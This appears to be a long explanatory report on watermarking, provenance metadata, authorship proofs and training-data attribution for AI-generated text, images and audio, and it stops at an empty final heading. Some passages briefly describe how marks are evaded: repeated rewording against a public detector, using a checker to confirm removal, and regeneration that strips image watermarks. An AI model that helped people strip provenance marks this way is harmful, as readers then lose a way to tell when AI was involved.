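The best evidence on whether watermarking lowers the quality of a model's answers comes from an experiment with Google's chatbot Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of users' requests to a watermarked model and an equal share to the same model without the mark, then compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test with another Google model, Gemma 7B, raters compared marked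 and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking added 0.57% to the time the model needed for each token. Google has since used the method in Gemini.

A thumbs-up is a crude measure, and results for explanatory answers may not hold for poetry. Gruber is also right that a keyed draw can produce a different word from an ordinary draw. But the ordinary draw is random too, so there is no more reason to consider its word the right one. The theorem and the tests both support the conclusion that marked text is no worse on average. The clearest drawback is that, in the configuration Google tested, repeated answers to the same prompt are more alike than they would be without the mark.

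### How Anthropic marks Claude's output

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new versions of its model Claude would mark their text, and confirmed on 14 August that they would use a version of SynthID-Text. It made the change to comply with EU law but applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. According to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched on or after 2 August 2026 have the mark from launch. Anthropic has since added it to some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.7. Neither document gives the number of tournament rounds or the detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot work out how much text the detector needs for a reliable result.

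The text mark contains nothing that could be used to identify the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. When Claude creates an image or another supported file, it also attaches a signed C2PA manifest, which states only that Claude made or processed the file.

Anyone can check a file with a free web tool, but access to the text detector is much narrower. During the current trial, Anthropic offers it to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and companies legally required to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access, but Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot yet test for the mark. A university could check a student's essay, but the student could not verify the result.

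In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson recalls that OpenAI was wary of a public detector because attackers could use it too. Someone with unlimited access could keep rewording a passage until the detector no longer flagged it.

Anthropic acknowledges that a positive result establishes little. Claude may have proofread, translated, summarised or converted something that a person wrote, and someone may have altered the text or combined it with other material afterwards. In the company's words, the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". It has no bearing on who owns the text or is legally responsible for it. A negative result does not prove that a person wrote the text, because the passage may be too short, a person may have rewritten it, or another company's model may have produced it with a different key.

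### Mistral's version

The French company Mistral released its own marks on 2 December 2026. Its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes a watermark for text and signed C2PA metadata for files. Both are always on in Vibe, Mistral's assistant. They are off by default for developers who build on its models, some of whom may want to use their own marking system. Organisations that run the software on their own machines have to supply their own watermark keys and signing certificate.

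According to KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026), Mistral's metadata show that AI was involved, who signed the file and when, but leave out the user, the organisation, the prompt and even the model's name. This is about as little as a provenance record can contain. Mistral marks generated text and speech, but not source code, transcriptions or user uploads.

The text mark descends from Aaronson's scheme. With only one key, that scheme would tend to give the same answer each time someone repeated a prompt, because the same context always leads to the same keyed numbers. According to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the company avoids this by keeping many sets of keys and secretly choosing one for each request. In Mistral's tests, the detector found 91–95% of marked responses of 256 tokens (about 200 words) at a target rate of one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked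 texts, which was better than a comparable version of SynthID-Text. At that rate, a publisher who tested 10,000 human submissions could expect about ten false accusations.

Unlike Anthropic, Mistral lets anyone test a text for the mark on a public web page. People can therefore check an accusation against them, but people who want to remove the mark can also use the page to test whether it is gone.

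### Pictures, sound and video

A picture has more room for a watermark than text does, because a program can change the colour of millions of pixels by amounts too small to notice. Many watermarking systems use two neural networks trained together, one to hide a string of bits in a picture and the other to read it back. During training, the designers can compress or otherwise distort the picture before the second network reads it, so that the networks learn to use patterns that survive these changes. The generator's operator then embeds a string that identifies the system in every output.

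*Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared three watermarks of this general type, HiDDeN, StegaStamp and MBRS. A mark counted as present if the detector read at least 85% of its bits correctly. An unmarked picture would match about half the bits by chance, and would almost never match 85 out of 100. StegaStamp classified 99% of the pictures correctly and the other two 100%. All three watermarks changed the picture slightly. On a standard fidelity scale, where higher is better, MBRS scored 44.8 decibels, HiDDeN 38.3 and StegaStamp 29.3.

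Other methods add the mark while the model generates the image. In 2022, Aaronson hoped to go further and mark an image at the level of its concepts, before it had any pixels, because he thought a pixel pattern would be too easy to remove. He did not know whether this would work.

A program can mark a sound recording by adding a signal too faint for listeners to notice and repeating it throughout, so the detector needs only a short clip. Some speech models build audio from tokens, and for these the keyed choice of tokens works as it does for text. Software can mark both the frames of a video and any soundtrack, and the detector can add up weak evidence from many frames.

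The watermark on the illustrator's cover would probably survive in the window and the background after she painted over the face. A detector would correctly report that the image model was involved.

### Finding a record again

One common method of fingerprinting shrinks a picture to a grid of grey pixels, nine across and eight down, and records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour on the right. This gives 64 bits. A resized copy of the cover will usually differ from the original in only a few of them, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about half. A service that holds an index of fingerprints can treat anything below, say, ten differences as a match. A higher limit finds more damaged copies but also wrongly matches more pictures that merely look alike. The information about a picture's origin is in the index entry, not in the fingerprint.

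A generating service can also use a log to identify its texts and pictures, but Dathathri and colleagues object that the log stores every user's interactions. Aaronson agrees that a log raises privacy problems, because answering questions about one text could reveal how other people had been using the model. He adds that a match may mean very little, since a person who writes down the first hundred prime numbers didn't necessarily get them from the model, even if they appear in its log. He accepts that logs might still be necessary in serious criminal cases. Supporters of the minimal mark think logs should stay closed because they can connect an output with an account, which a minimal watermark cannot do.

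Soft binding combines these methods with a fuller record. Suppose the painting program stores a copy of the illustrator's manifests in an online repository, under an identifier that it also hides in the cover as a watermark. A reader who has only a screenshot can recover the history in four steps:

1. The reader's software extracts the identifier from the screenshot, or computes a fingerprint if there is no watermark.
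2. It sends the identifier or fingerprint to the repository.
3. The repository returns the matching manifests.
4. The software checks their signatures.

The signatures will pass, but the hard binding will fail because the screenshot does not have the same bytes as the original file. Soft binding finds a record that probably belongs to the content, but the reader still has to decide whether the screenshot and the thumbnail in the manifest show the same picture. Soft binding also allows a small mark to lead to a full record. But if that record contains the illustrator's prompts and edits, the mark reveals a good deal about her to anyone who can search the repository, even if the mark is only a number.

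### Working back from the output

All these methods require someone to add a mark or store an entry in advance. Investigators would like to identify the source model from the output alone. For text, commercial detectors look for stylistic habits, such as words and sentence patterns that a model uses often. Dathathri and colleagues warn that these tools perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often. The tools are also likely to get worse as models write more like people.

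According to Lin and colleagues, a 2019 study showed that each generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, leaves a distinctive pattern in its pictures. Later researchers trained software to recognise these patterns. Others added artificial patterns to the training data, and these patterns passed into the model and its outputs. Many of these methods require some access to the model or its data, which an outside investigator may not have.

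Lin and colleagues propose a different test for generators that turn one picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. An encoder network slightly changes the input before generation, and a decoder network learns to reconstruct the input from the finished output. The generator stays as it is. To test a picture, the operator uses the decoder to reconstruct the supposed input, runs it through the encoder and the generator again, and measures how far the new picture differs from the one being tested. If the generator made the tested picture, the two should be nearly identical.

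The main tests used Pix2Pix, a generator that produces pictures of building façades from simple diagrams. The average error per pixel was between 2.65 and 13.28 for pictures from the system, and between 33 and about 87 for real photographs and the output of other models. With the limit at 20, the test classified every picture correctly. The encoder and decoder also worked with a second generator, CycleGAN.

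The perfect score warrants some caution because Lin and colleagues placed the limit roughly halfway between the two ranges they had observed, and because Pix2Pix and CycleGAN are much older and simpler than the diffusion models people now use. The method also requires the operator to encode each input before generation, so it doesn't work on untouched outputs and is closer to a watermark than to forensic detection. Its main novelty is that it recovers the input. Unlike with an ordinary watermark, the illustrator could use it to show that a disputed picture came from her sketch. But recovering the input also reveals more about the user than supporters of a minimal mark would want.

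### Writing, editing and translating

The most common criticism of these marks is that they treat very different uses of AI alike. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications staff who write a press release themselves and ask Claude to tidy or translate it. The result may carry an AI mark. Similarly, Mistral's detector may flag an entire document when a model wrote only part of it.

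When a model lightly proofreads a text, as in the worked example, the copied words carry almost no signal, and Anthropic confirms that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation may be too few to detect. In a translation, however, the model chooses every word. If a novelist wrote a book in Polish and had Claude translate it into English, the English text would be marked as strongly as one that Claude had invented. Conversely, someone who takes a plot and an argument from Claude and writes them out in their own words produces a text with no mark to detect.

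Earp and three colleagues argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026) that, in academic publishing, even perfect detection may correlate poorly with how much a person contributed intellectually. The objection is sound, and better technology would not remove it, because the mark records who chose the words, not where the ideas came from. Anthropic replies that the watermark tests only whether Claude was involved and was never evidence of authorship. That is a fair defence of the mark, but it does little to protect people whose readers, teachers or employers take "AI detected" to mean "AI wrote it".

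The strength of the signal does not, in general, show how much a model contributed to a text, because it also depends on how free the model was in choosing words. In the one-round example, the mean bit is about 0.56 both for a text in which the model chose half the words at even odds and for one in which it chose every word at odds of 85 to 15. Some defenders still hope to learn more from the signal's strength. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, answers the fear that the mark will be a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI, and suggests that its relative presence might indicate how much Claude contributed. That may be roughly true within one kind of text.

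Another possibility is to locate the marked passages. Aaronson thought that a detector could, in principle, tell which parts of a long text probably came from the model and which probably did not. That would help an author who had added one generated paragraph to a long report, but not the novelist, whose translated book would be marked throughout.

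## The case for proof held by the human creator

An AI mark on the novelist's translated book does not identify the novelist, and a trusted manifest on the illustrator's cover names two software companies but not the illustrator. Some people conclude that evidence of authorship must come from the person claiming it. The illustrator has the sketch and the rejected pictures, and only she can explain why she repainted the face. C2PA accepts part of this argument. Its *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that since version 2.0 the standard has focused on identifying the software or device that signs a manifest. It recommends the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) specifications for identifying people and organisations.

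A creator may need to show that she stands behind a work, and CAWG's identity assertion is meant for this. She may also need to defeat a rival's claim to the work, and Lee and colleagues propose a scheme for doing so with diffusion images.

### Signing with a name

An identity assertion is an entry in a manifest with its own signature, separate from the software company's. Under the 2024 draft of *Identity Assertion*, the painting program would add the illustrator's name to her cover in four steps:

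1. The program writes the ordinary assertions, such as the list of edits and the hard binding.
2. It lists the assertions that she wants to endorse, with their hashes. The list must include the hard binding. She can add a role, such as creator, editor, publisher or translator.
3. Whoever controls her identity credential signs the list.
4. The program puts the signed list in the manifest and then signs the claim with its own key.

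If a forger copies the signed list into a different picture, the hard binding won't match and the check will fail. A manifest can hold several identity assertions, and one can cover another, so the publisher could sign for its own part and also endorse the illustrator's signature. CAWG has revised the specification since the draft. *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026), from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, the industry body that hosts CAWG, reports the approval of version 1.3, which mainly removed some optional fields that no known software used.

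A large organisation can sign with its own certificate, but most individuals do not have one, so an intermediary called an identity claims aggregator can sign for them. The illustrator first proves her identity to the aggregator. Each time she exports a picture, her software sends the aggregator the list of assertions and a token for her account. The aggregator returns a signed credential that ties the facts it has checked to that one file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* lists five kinds of fact: a government identity document, control of a web domain, membership of an organisation, control of a social media account and control of a cryptocurrency wallet. Each entry includes the date of the check and the name of the service that supplied the information.

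Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. A passport check supports a legal name, but a social media entry shows only that she controlled an account on a certain day. The reader also has to trust the aggregator. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, its software treats every aggregator as untrusted unless it is on an approved list, for the same reason that C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate issuers. Two illustrators may also share a name, and an impostor may register a name spelled with lookalike letters.

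The assertion proves much less about what she did. *Identity Assertion* advises reading the signature as a sign that the named person authorised the work or took part in it. That would be true of both the illustrator and an art director who only approved the cover. Yakoa (2025), a digital rights company, points out that the aggregator vouches for a person's identity, while the person certifies their own role. The other customer could therefore sign his one-line picture as its creator. The *Identity Assertion* draft also says that nobody should read the assertion as evidence of ownership.

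It is also uncertain how long these identities will last. Eric Scouten, a co-chair of CAWG, told the Decentralized Identity Foundation that someone who finds his work in 2030 or 2040 should be able to attribute it to him with confidence, but that such lasting identity is still "shaky". An entry that points to a social media account does little to identify the creator once the account has closed.

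### Why the first claim may be false

If the illustrator posts the generated picture online before signing anything, a rival can download it and add an identity assertion naming him as the creator, and every signature will pass validation. If he also time-stamps the picture before she does, the earlier date will support his claim.

A secret watermark does not settle the matter either. The illustrator could hide a pattern in the picture and later reveal the key to show that she knew the pattern was there. But the rival can add a second pattern with his own key. He can also work backwards from the picture to construct a key whose pattern seems to have been there all along. Cryptographers call these ambiguity attacks. A publisher judging the dispute then has two working keys and has to rely on dates.

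Lee and colleagues find the same dependence in NoisePrints, an earlier scheme that computes a diffusion model's starting noise from a secret held by the creator. Anyone can produce a secret for a candidate noise pattern, so rival claims still depend on who registered first, and the proof is useless once the secret leaks.

### A seed made from the creator's name

Lee and colleagues avoid the race by linking a picture to its maker before the picture is generated. Their scheme is for latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and then expand it into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latent is 16,384 numbers.

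A rival is assumed to have the picture, the prompt, the settings and the illustrator's entire stored recipe, and to be able to run the same model. He wants to find a recipe under his own name that produces nearly the same picture.

The illustrator begins by registering a public identifier. Then, instead of letting the generator pick a seed, she computes one:

seed = H(identifier; settings, encoded prompt, random bits)

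H is a keyed hash function (HMAC-SHA3), with her identifier as the key. New random bits give a new seed, so she can still make as many variations as she likes. She keeps the settings, prompt and random bits for each picture, and she can publish them because nothing in the scheme is secret.

If the rival enters the same recipe under his own identifier, he gets a different seed and a different picture. Knowing her seed doesn't help him, since he can't find random bits that produce it under his identifier. His best method is to try inputs blindly and hope that one produces a picture like hers. For the same reason, he can't claim a photograph or any other picture that already exists, though a time-stamp would let him do so.

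In a dispute, the illustrator gives an adjudicator the contested picture, her identifier and the stored recipe. If someone has rotated or shifted the picture, she also explains how to line it up with the original. The adjudicator can be a program that anyone can rerun. It does the following:

1. It regenerates the original from her recipe.
2. It generates several thousand more pictures from the same prompt and settings, with random starting noise.
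3. It computes a similarity score between the original and each of these pictures.
4. It fits a curve to the scores, which shows how often chance alone produces a given degree of similarity.
5. It scores the contested picture against the original and uses the curve to estimate the probability that a random attempt would match as well.

For two latents *x* and *y*, each made up of *d* numbers, the score is

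S = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d) / d

For unrelated pictures, the positive and negative products largely cancel out, so the score is usually near zero. For a close copy, most products are positive, so the score is high. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a compressed copy scored 8.6.

A judge then accepts the claim if the estimated probability, with a margin for error, is below a limit set in advance. The strictest limit that Lee and colleagues use is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. They prove that, if the hash function is secure, a rival who makes *Q* attempts succeeds with a probability of at most about *Q* times the limit. A billion attempts at the strictest limit would give the rival less than one chance in a million.

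### How far to trust the number

Nobody can check a probability of one in a quadrillion by counting, since that would take at least a quadrillion pictures. With the fitted curve, about 8,000 pictures are enough for 99.9% confidence, but only if the scores follow a curve of the assumed type. Lee and colleagues argue that they should, because each score is an average over thousands of numbers that rarely take extreme values.

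They checked the curve down to a probability of 2⁻¹⁷, or about one in 131,000. For each of 100 prompts, they fitted it to 1,024 scores and compared it with the results of 131,072 further generations. Without the safety margin, the curve understated the rival's chances for some prompts, by a factor of nearly four in the worst case. With the margin, it overstated them for every prompt, by a factor of 4 to 16. These results are reassuring within the tested range, but reaching 2⁻⁵⁰ requires extrapolating by a further factor of more than eight billion, so the headline figure is a calculation, not a measured error rate.

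If the adjudicator doubts the curve, they can instead count how many random pictures are as close to the original as the contested one. Finding none among about 7,000 would support a limit of roughly one in a thousand on the chance of a match that close. That limit is too loose to rule out a determined rival, who could try a few thousand seeds in an afternoon.

The scheme did very well in tests of genuine claims. Lee and colleagues used 100 prompts on each of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL. They left some pictures untouched and altered others with noise, compression or small geometric changes, such as a rotation of up to three degrees. The adjudicator wrongly rejected a genuine claim in only one of 48 combinations of model, alteration and limit, where it rejected one of 100 very heavily compressed pictures. No unrelated picture passed. Lee and colleagues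 also had a diffusion model redraw the pictures, which removes many watermarks, and the adjudicator still traced every one. The geometric test was lenient, though, because the adjudicator knew exactly how to realign each picture.

The practical conditions are harder to meet. The illustrator needs a generator that lets her set the seed. The scheme also works only while the exact model still exists, as with any rerun of a stored recipe. If a company won't release its commercial model, a trusted adjudicator would need confidential access to it.

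Because the proof relies on no secrets and the illustrator's identifier is public, anyone can use the identifier to compute a seed and generate a picture that passes as hers. The proof can support her own claim that she made a picture, but it would be unsafe to use it to attribute an offensive picture to her.

### Describing a text passage by passage

The novelist's readers may misunderstand what the model did. Xexéo proposes that writers describe AI's part at whatever scale fits, from a whole document down to a paragraph. The basic description covers form, generation and evaluation. A fuller version adds intent, control and traceability. Traceability concerns whether prompts, logs, model versions and intermediate drafts are available.

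Xexéo keeps the facets separate because they can vary independently. An author may keep close control throughout a long conversation with a model, and a passage may have complete logs even though nobody checked it properly. A model may supply an idea without writing any of the sentences. The novelist could declare that a model translated every paragraph from her own Polish text and that she checked the result. One statement would be enough for the whole book, whereas a scientific paper with a single generated section would need a more detailed description.

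Some institutions already ask for part of this. Xexéo reports that guidance from IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many journals, requires authors to name the AI system, identify the sections it affected and describe the level of use. Since March 2026 the Brazilian research funder CNPq has required researchers to declare the tool and its purpose. Most policies do not ask authors to distinguish a grammar check from help with the argument.

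Xexéo offers the facets as a vocabulary for disclosure, not a detector, and applies them to the article that proposes them. A writer who wants to pass off a generated paragraph as a corrected one can label it that way. Structured questions can't ensure that a statement is true, but there is some evidence that they help honest writers. According to Xexéo, an evaluation of DAISY, a disclosure form for academic authors, showed that such a form can make statements more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable.

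Drafting histories can support a declaration. Many word processors keep dated versions of a document, and some writing tools also log what a person types and pastes. Two years of Polish drafts would be good evidence that the novelist wrote the original, especially if an independent service recorded the dates, because a model can now produce plausible fake drafts in minutes. A log of a single writing session is much weaker evidence because it records how the words entered the document but not where they came from. Someone can read a chatbot's answer in one window and type it into another, and the log will show ordinary typing. A pasted paragraph, meanwhile, may come from the writer's own notes.

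### What people in the creative industries want to know

*Content Authenticities* (Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online workshop held in July 2024 with 34 participants from fields such as creative industry policy, media studies, communication design and games. The participants split into three groups, each of which watched three short videos. They discussed how the use of AI would affect what they wanted to know, first as viewers and then as news editors who had to verify the material. They also chose the details they considered important from a list, which they could add to. The researchers analysed 275 written notes and 221 minutes of recorded discussion.

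Participants found a simple division between human and AI content unsatisfying. They wanted to know what the AI had generated or changed, and whether it had altered the meaning or only sharpened the picture. They also kept returning to why someone had made the work and why they had used AI. Some saw provenance as a way for creators to keep control. One said it was important for "small creators and artists to have control over what they've created", and another thought it could help creators find altered versions of their work.

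The emphasis on intent favours evidence from the creator, because software can record that the illustrator repainted the face but not that she disliked the model's version. Statements of intent are also the hardest to verify, however, and participants did not want them for every kind of work. One wanted to know the intent behind news but was happy for it to remain a mystery in art.

The study is limited evidence of what working creators want. Moruzzi and colleagues recruited people who were already interested in provenance and did not require them to make creative work for a living. They asked participants to imagine themselves as viewers and editors, not as artists defending a claim. They acknowledge that their list of details may have influenced participants' choices.

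### The two covers compared

The illustrator and the other customer can both register an identifier, compute their seeds from it and sign the result. If both took every precaution open to them, they would have the following evidence:

| Evidence | The illustrator | The other customer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity assertion with the role of creator | Valid | Valid |
| Seed computed from a registered identifier | Valid | Valid |
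| Time-stamp on the finished cover | Valid | Valid |
| Sketch time-stamped before generation | Yes | No |
| Dated set of all the generated pictures | Four, of which she chose one | One |
| Layered file that shows the repainted face | Yes | No |

The identity assertion and the seed protect both people against a thief, but they do not show whether one contributed more than the other. Only ordinary working materials show that, and they are also the easiest to fake. The illustrator could generate three more pictures after a dispute began and say that she had rejected them at the time, so she needs a time-stamp on the whole set from the day she made it. A time-stamp can't settle who made a picture, but it is useful here because a rival who copied the finished cover is unlikely to have an older sketch for it.

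The seed-based proof is also a poor measure of creative choice. It depends on how unlikely the picture would be if the prompt and settings stayed the same and only the seed changed. The seed is a random number, while the prompt and sketch are the illustrator's own work, so the proof is strongest when chance decided most of the picture. If her sketch fixed the composition so firmly that every seed gave much the same picture, her result would hardly stand out from the adjudicator's random samples, and the proof would be weaker. This helps against a rival who feeds her finished picture into the model as a reference image, since every seed would then give him something similar and the adjudicator should reject his claim.

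The score also falls as she repaints more of the cover by hand, because the adjudicator compares the cover with the picture the model first produced. If she painted over nearly everything, she would have a much better claim to be the author in the ordinary sense, but she might no longer be able to prove it this way.

The proof can favour the wrong person. Suppose the creator dictated the prompt to an assistant, who ran the model under his own identifier, while she chose the picture. The adjudicator would correctly find that the assistant's recipe produced the picture. To show that the choices were hers, she would need the sketch, their messages or a witness, and even then a court might not give her the rights.

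## The case for tracing credit back to training data

The illustrator asked the image model for a picture in oils. The model could imitate oil paint because its developer had trained it on pictures by oil painters. Neither her sketch nor her signed manifests name those painters, but some people think they deserve credit too. *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as connecting generated content both to the people responsible for generating it and to the training data behind it. The paper relates this to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which lets authors claim authorship of a work even after they have sold the economic rights. The treaty leaves the details to national law, and it is unclear whether the right extends to the output of a model trained on the work.

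Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training work contributed to a particular output, a contribution that the hashes in a manifest cannot show. Many of its supporters also want payments to be based on these estimates.

### Removing a work and training again

The most direct way to define a work's contribution is to compare two models. A developer trains one on the whole collection and another on everything except the work in question, then computes how probable the output is under each. For an output *x* and a training work *k*:

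contribution of k = log p(x, full model) − log p(x, model trained without k)

The result is positive if the output is more probable under the full model than under the model without the work, and close to zero if the two probabilities are about the same. For text, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens. For a diffusion model, the exact probability takes too long to compute, so *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower bound instead, which is closely related to the model's error when it removes noise from the picture.

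This is a causal measure, because apart from chance the two models differ only in whether they were trained on the work. It also takes far too much computation to use for every work. Murata and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They left out a whole class at a time, and training took about 207 hours, or roughly 20 hours per model. At that rate, leaving out each of the 50,000 training pictures in turn would take more than a century. LAION-400M, which developers have used to train much larger image models, contains 400 million pictures.

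Some difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs on the same collection give slightly different models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect of leaving out one item is very sensitive to this randomness. Close substitutes are also a problem. If the collection contains a painting and a faithful copy, leaving out either one changes little, so each scores almost nothing, even if leaving out both would make the model much worse. For this reason, Murata and colleagues reject adding up the scores of single works to get a group's contribution.

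### Estimating the change

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a work without retraining the model. The formula, which Sindlinger and colleagues apply to language models, is

I(z, x) = ∇L(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Its terms are:

- *L(z)* is the loss on the training work *z*, a number that is high when the model predicts the work badly. *L(x)* is the loss on the output.
- *∇L(z)* is the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss on *z* would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. *∇L(x)* is the same list for the output.
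- *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how strongly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. *H⁻¹* is its inverse.
- The sign *ᵀ* means that the software multiplies the two sides entry by entry and adds up the results.

Training should end at weights where the gradients of the loss on all the works sum to zero. Removing a work *z* shifts that point, and *H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)*, where *H* is the curvature of the loss, estimates the direction and relative size of the shift. Multiplying by *∇L(x)* gives a score for how much the shift would raise the loss on the output *x*. For a model with a single weight, gradients of 0.6 and 0.5 and a curvature of 2 give a score of 0.6 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.15. Dividing the score by the number of training works gives the estimated change in loss, so removing *z* from a collection of 1,000 works would raise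 the loss on *x* by about 0.00015.

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert, so gradient methods simplify it. The crudest leaves *H* out and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer of the network using smaller matrices, and TRAK and D-TRAK compress the gradients first. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. All these methods require the model's weights and its training data, so an artist cannot run them on a commercial model without the company's help.

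Unlearning is another way to measure the same quantity. Murata and colleagues briefly train the full model to behave as though it had never been trained on a certain group of pictures. To remove an artistic style, they train the model to respond to a prompt in that style as the original model would respond to the same subject in another style. They then compare the probability of the output before and after this training.

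In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) use a method that adjusts the model to make it worse at producing a given output, with a penalty that protects its other abilities. The method then measures which training pictures the model has also become worse at reconstructing, and these are the likely contributors. This takes only one adjustment per output, but the software still has to test every training picture.

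### Searching for resemblance

Similarity search doesn't require the generative model. A separate neural network, such as CLIP or DINO, converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar lists. The software stores the training set's embeddings and finds those closest to the output's in a fraction of a second.

*Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) matches generated images to training images by comparing descriptions of them. A model describes each image as a set of short statements in a fixed vocabulary, for example that a garment has a certain silhouette, material or pattern. Together the statements form a knowledge graph, and the training images that share the most features with the output rank highest. A person can read the list of shared features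 and disagree with it, whereas a similarity score does not show why the images match.

| Method | What it measures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without a work or group | Change in the output's probability | Causal, measured directly |
| Influence functions and gradient methods | Estimate of that change from gradients | Causal, estimated |
| Unlearning | Change after a short adjustment of the model | Causal, estimated |
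| Embedding search | Closeness of two embeddings | Resemblance |
| Knowledge graphs | Number of shared features | Resemblance |

Wang and colleagues combine unlearning with a search for nearby pictures. They ran their slow unlearning method on thousands of generated pictures and trained an embedding to reproduce its rankings. In this embedding, the training pictures closest to a generated picture are the ones that probably influenced it most.

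### Tests on images

Wang and colleagues tested all these approaches except knowledge graphs on a model trained on 100,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they used every method to rank the training pictures by influence. For each method, they then removed the top-ranked pictures, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much worse it had become at the generated picture. The table gives the increase in loss, in thousandths, for a selection of methods.

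| Method | Time per output | 500 pictures removed | 4,000 pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Embedding search (DINO) | 12 milliseconds | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Embedding trained on unlearning results | 19 milliseconds | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Gradient method (D-TRAK) | 47 seconds | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 |

Even removing random pictures raised the loss by 3.5, so only the excess over that figure counts. Plain embedding search achieved a little over half the excess of the best method with 500 pictures removed, and almost two-thirds with 4,000. Resemblance is therefore evidence of influence, but it misses a good deal. The time taken by attribution matters because this model needed only 21.5 seconds to generate a picture, and image services typically charge five to ten cents for one. A two-hour attribution would cost far more than the sale brings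 in. Wang and colleagues also trained their fast search for Stable Diffusion, a much larger model. Retraining that model repeatedly was too expensive, so they could only check whether the search agreed with the slow method.

Murata and colleagues could compare their estimates with actual retraining because they worked with a few large groups of training images. On CIFAR-10, their method agreed with retraining on the most influential class for 72.7% of 2,048 generated pictures, compared with 66.2% for similarity search and 10% for guessing. It took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. When the groups were 16 artistic styles, agreement on the most influential one fell to 45.6% for their method and 33.8% for similarity search. If a fee went to the artists of the top-ranked style, it would go to the wrong artists for more than half of the pictures, even with the better method.

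The evidence for knowledge graphs is thinner. Aivalis and colleagues ran ten removal experiments on a small model that generates pictures of clothes. A similarity score averaged 0.534 before the removals. It fell to 0.500 when they removed training examples selected using the graph, and to 0.498 when they removed those selected by an embedding search. They report no comparison with random removals, so part of the drop may come from retraining or from having less data.

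Aivalis and colleagues also applied the method to pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. They listed 1,519 features that appeared when an AI system converted ordinary pictures into this style, and found all but 40 in frames from ten Ghibli films. The matches were spread almost evenly over the films, which they take as a sign that the system had absorbed the style broadly. However, the descriptions of the features may be general enough to fit many animated films, and a comparison with another studio's work would have helped to settle this.

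### Tests on text and music

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on text, using cases where they knew in advance which sentences mattered. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models on the same text without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself") or a mention of both Warsaw and Poland. If only the model trained on the full text learned the grammar or the fact, the removed sentences were the likely source. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

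The best result was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". For reflexives the figure was at most 30%, and for facts it was at most 35% in one collection and 26% in Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only half of it, for example Paris without France. Such sentences may have helped, because a model is more likely to answer "Paris" if the word appeared often in its training data. But payment for a fact might then go to pages that merely mention the city instead of to a newspaper that reported the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in these scores could lead to unfair compensation.

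BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found the reflexive sentences every time but did worse on most of the other tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that published benchmarks conflict on whether keyword search beats gradient methods, so there is no agreed best method for text.

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treated each musical artist's catalogue as a single unit, since the money would go to the artist and not to the song. They trained an audio model further on 22 catalogues, repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time, and measured the effect on 200 generated pieces. Two methods of estimating influence ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in size by a factor of about 1,000. For 6 of the 22 artists under one method and 3 under the other, the score tended to fall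 when the true contribution rose. The scores showed the same lack of precision in a second experiment, which used 100 artists and written melodies and chords instead of recordings.

### How EKILA turns scores into royalties

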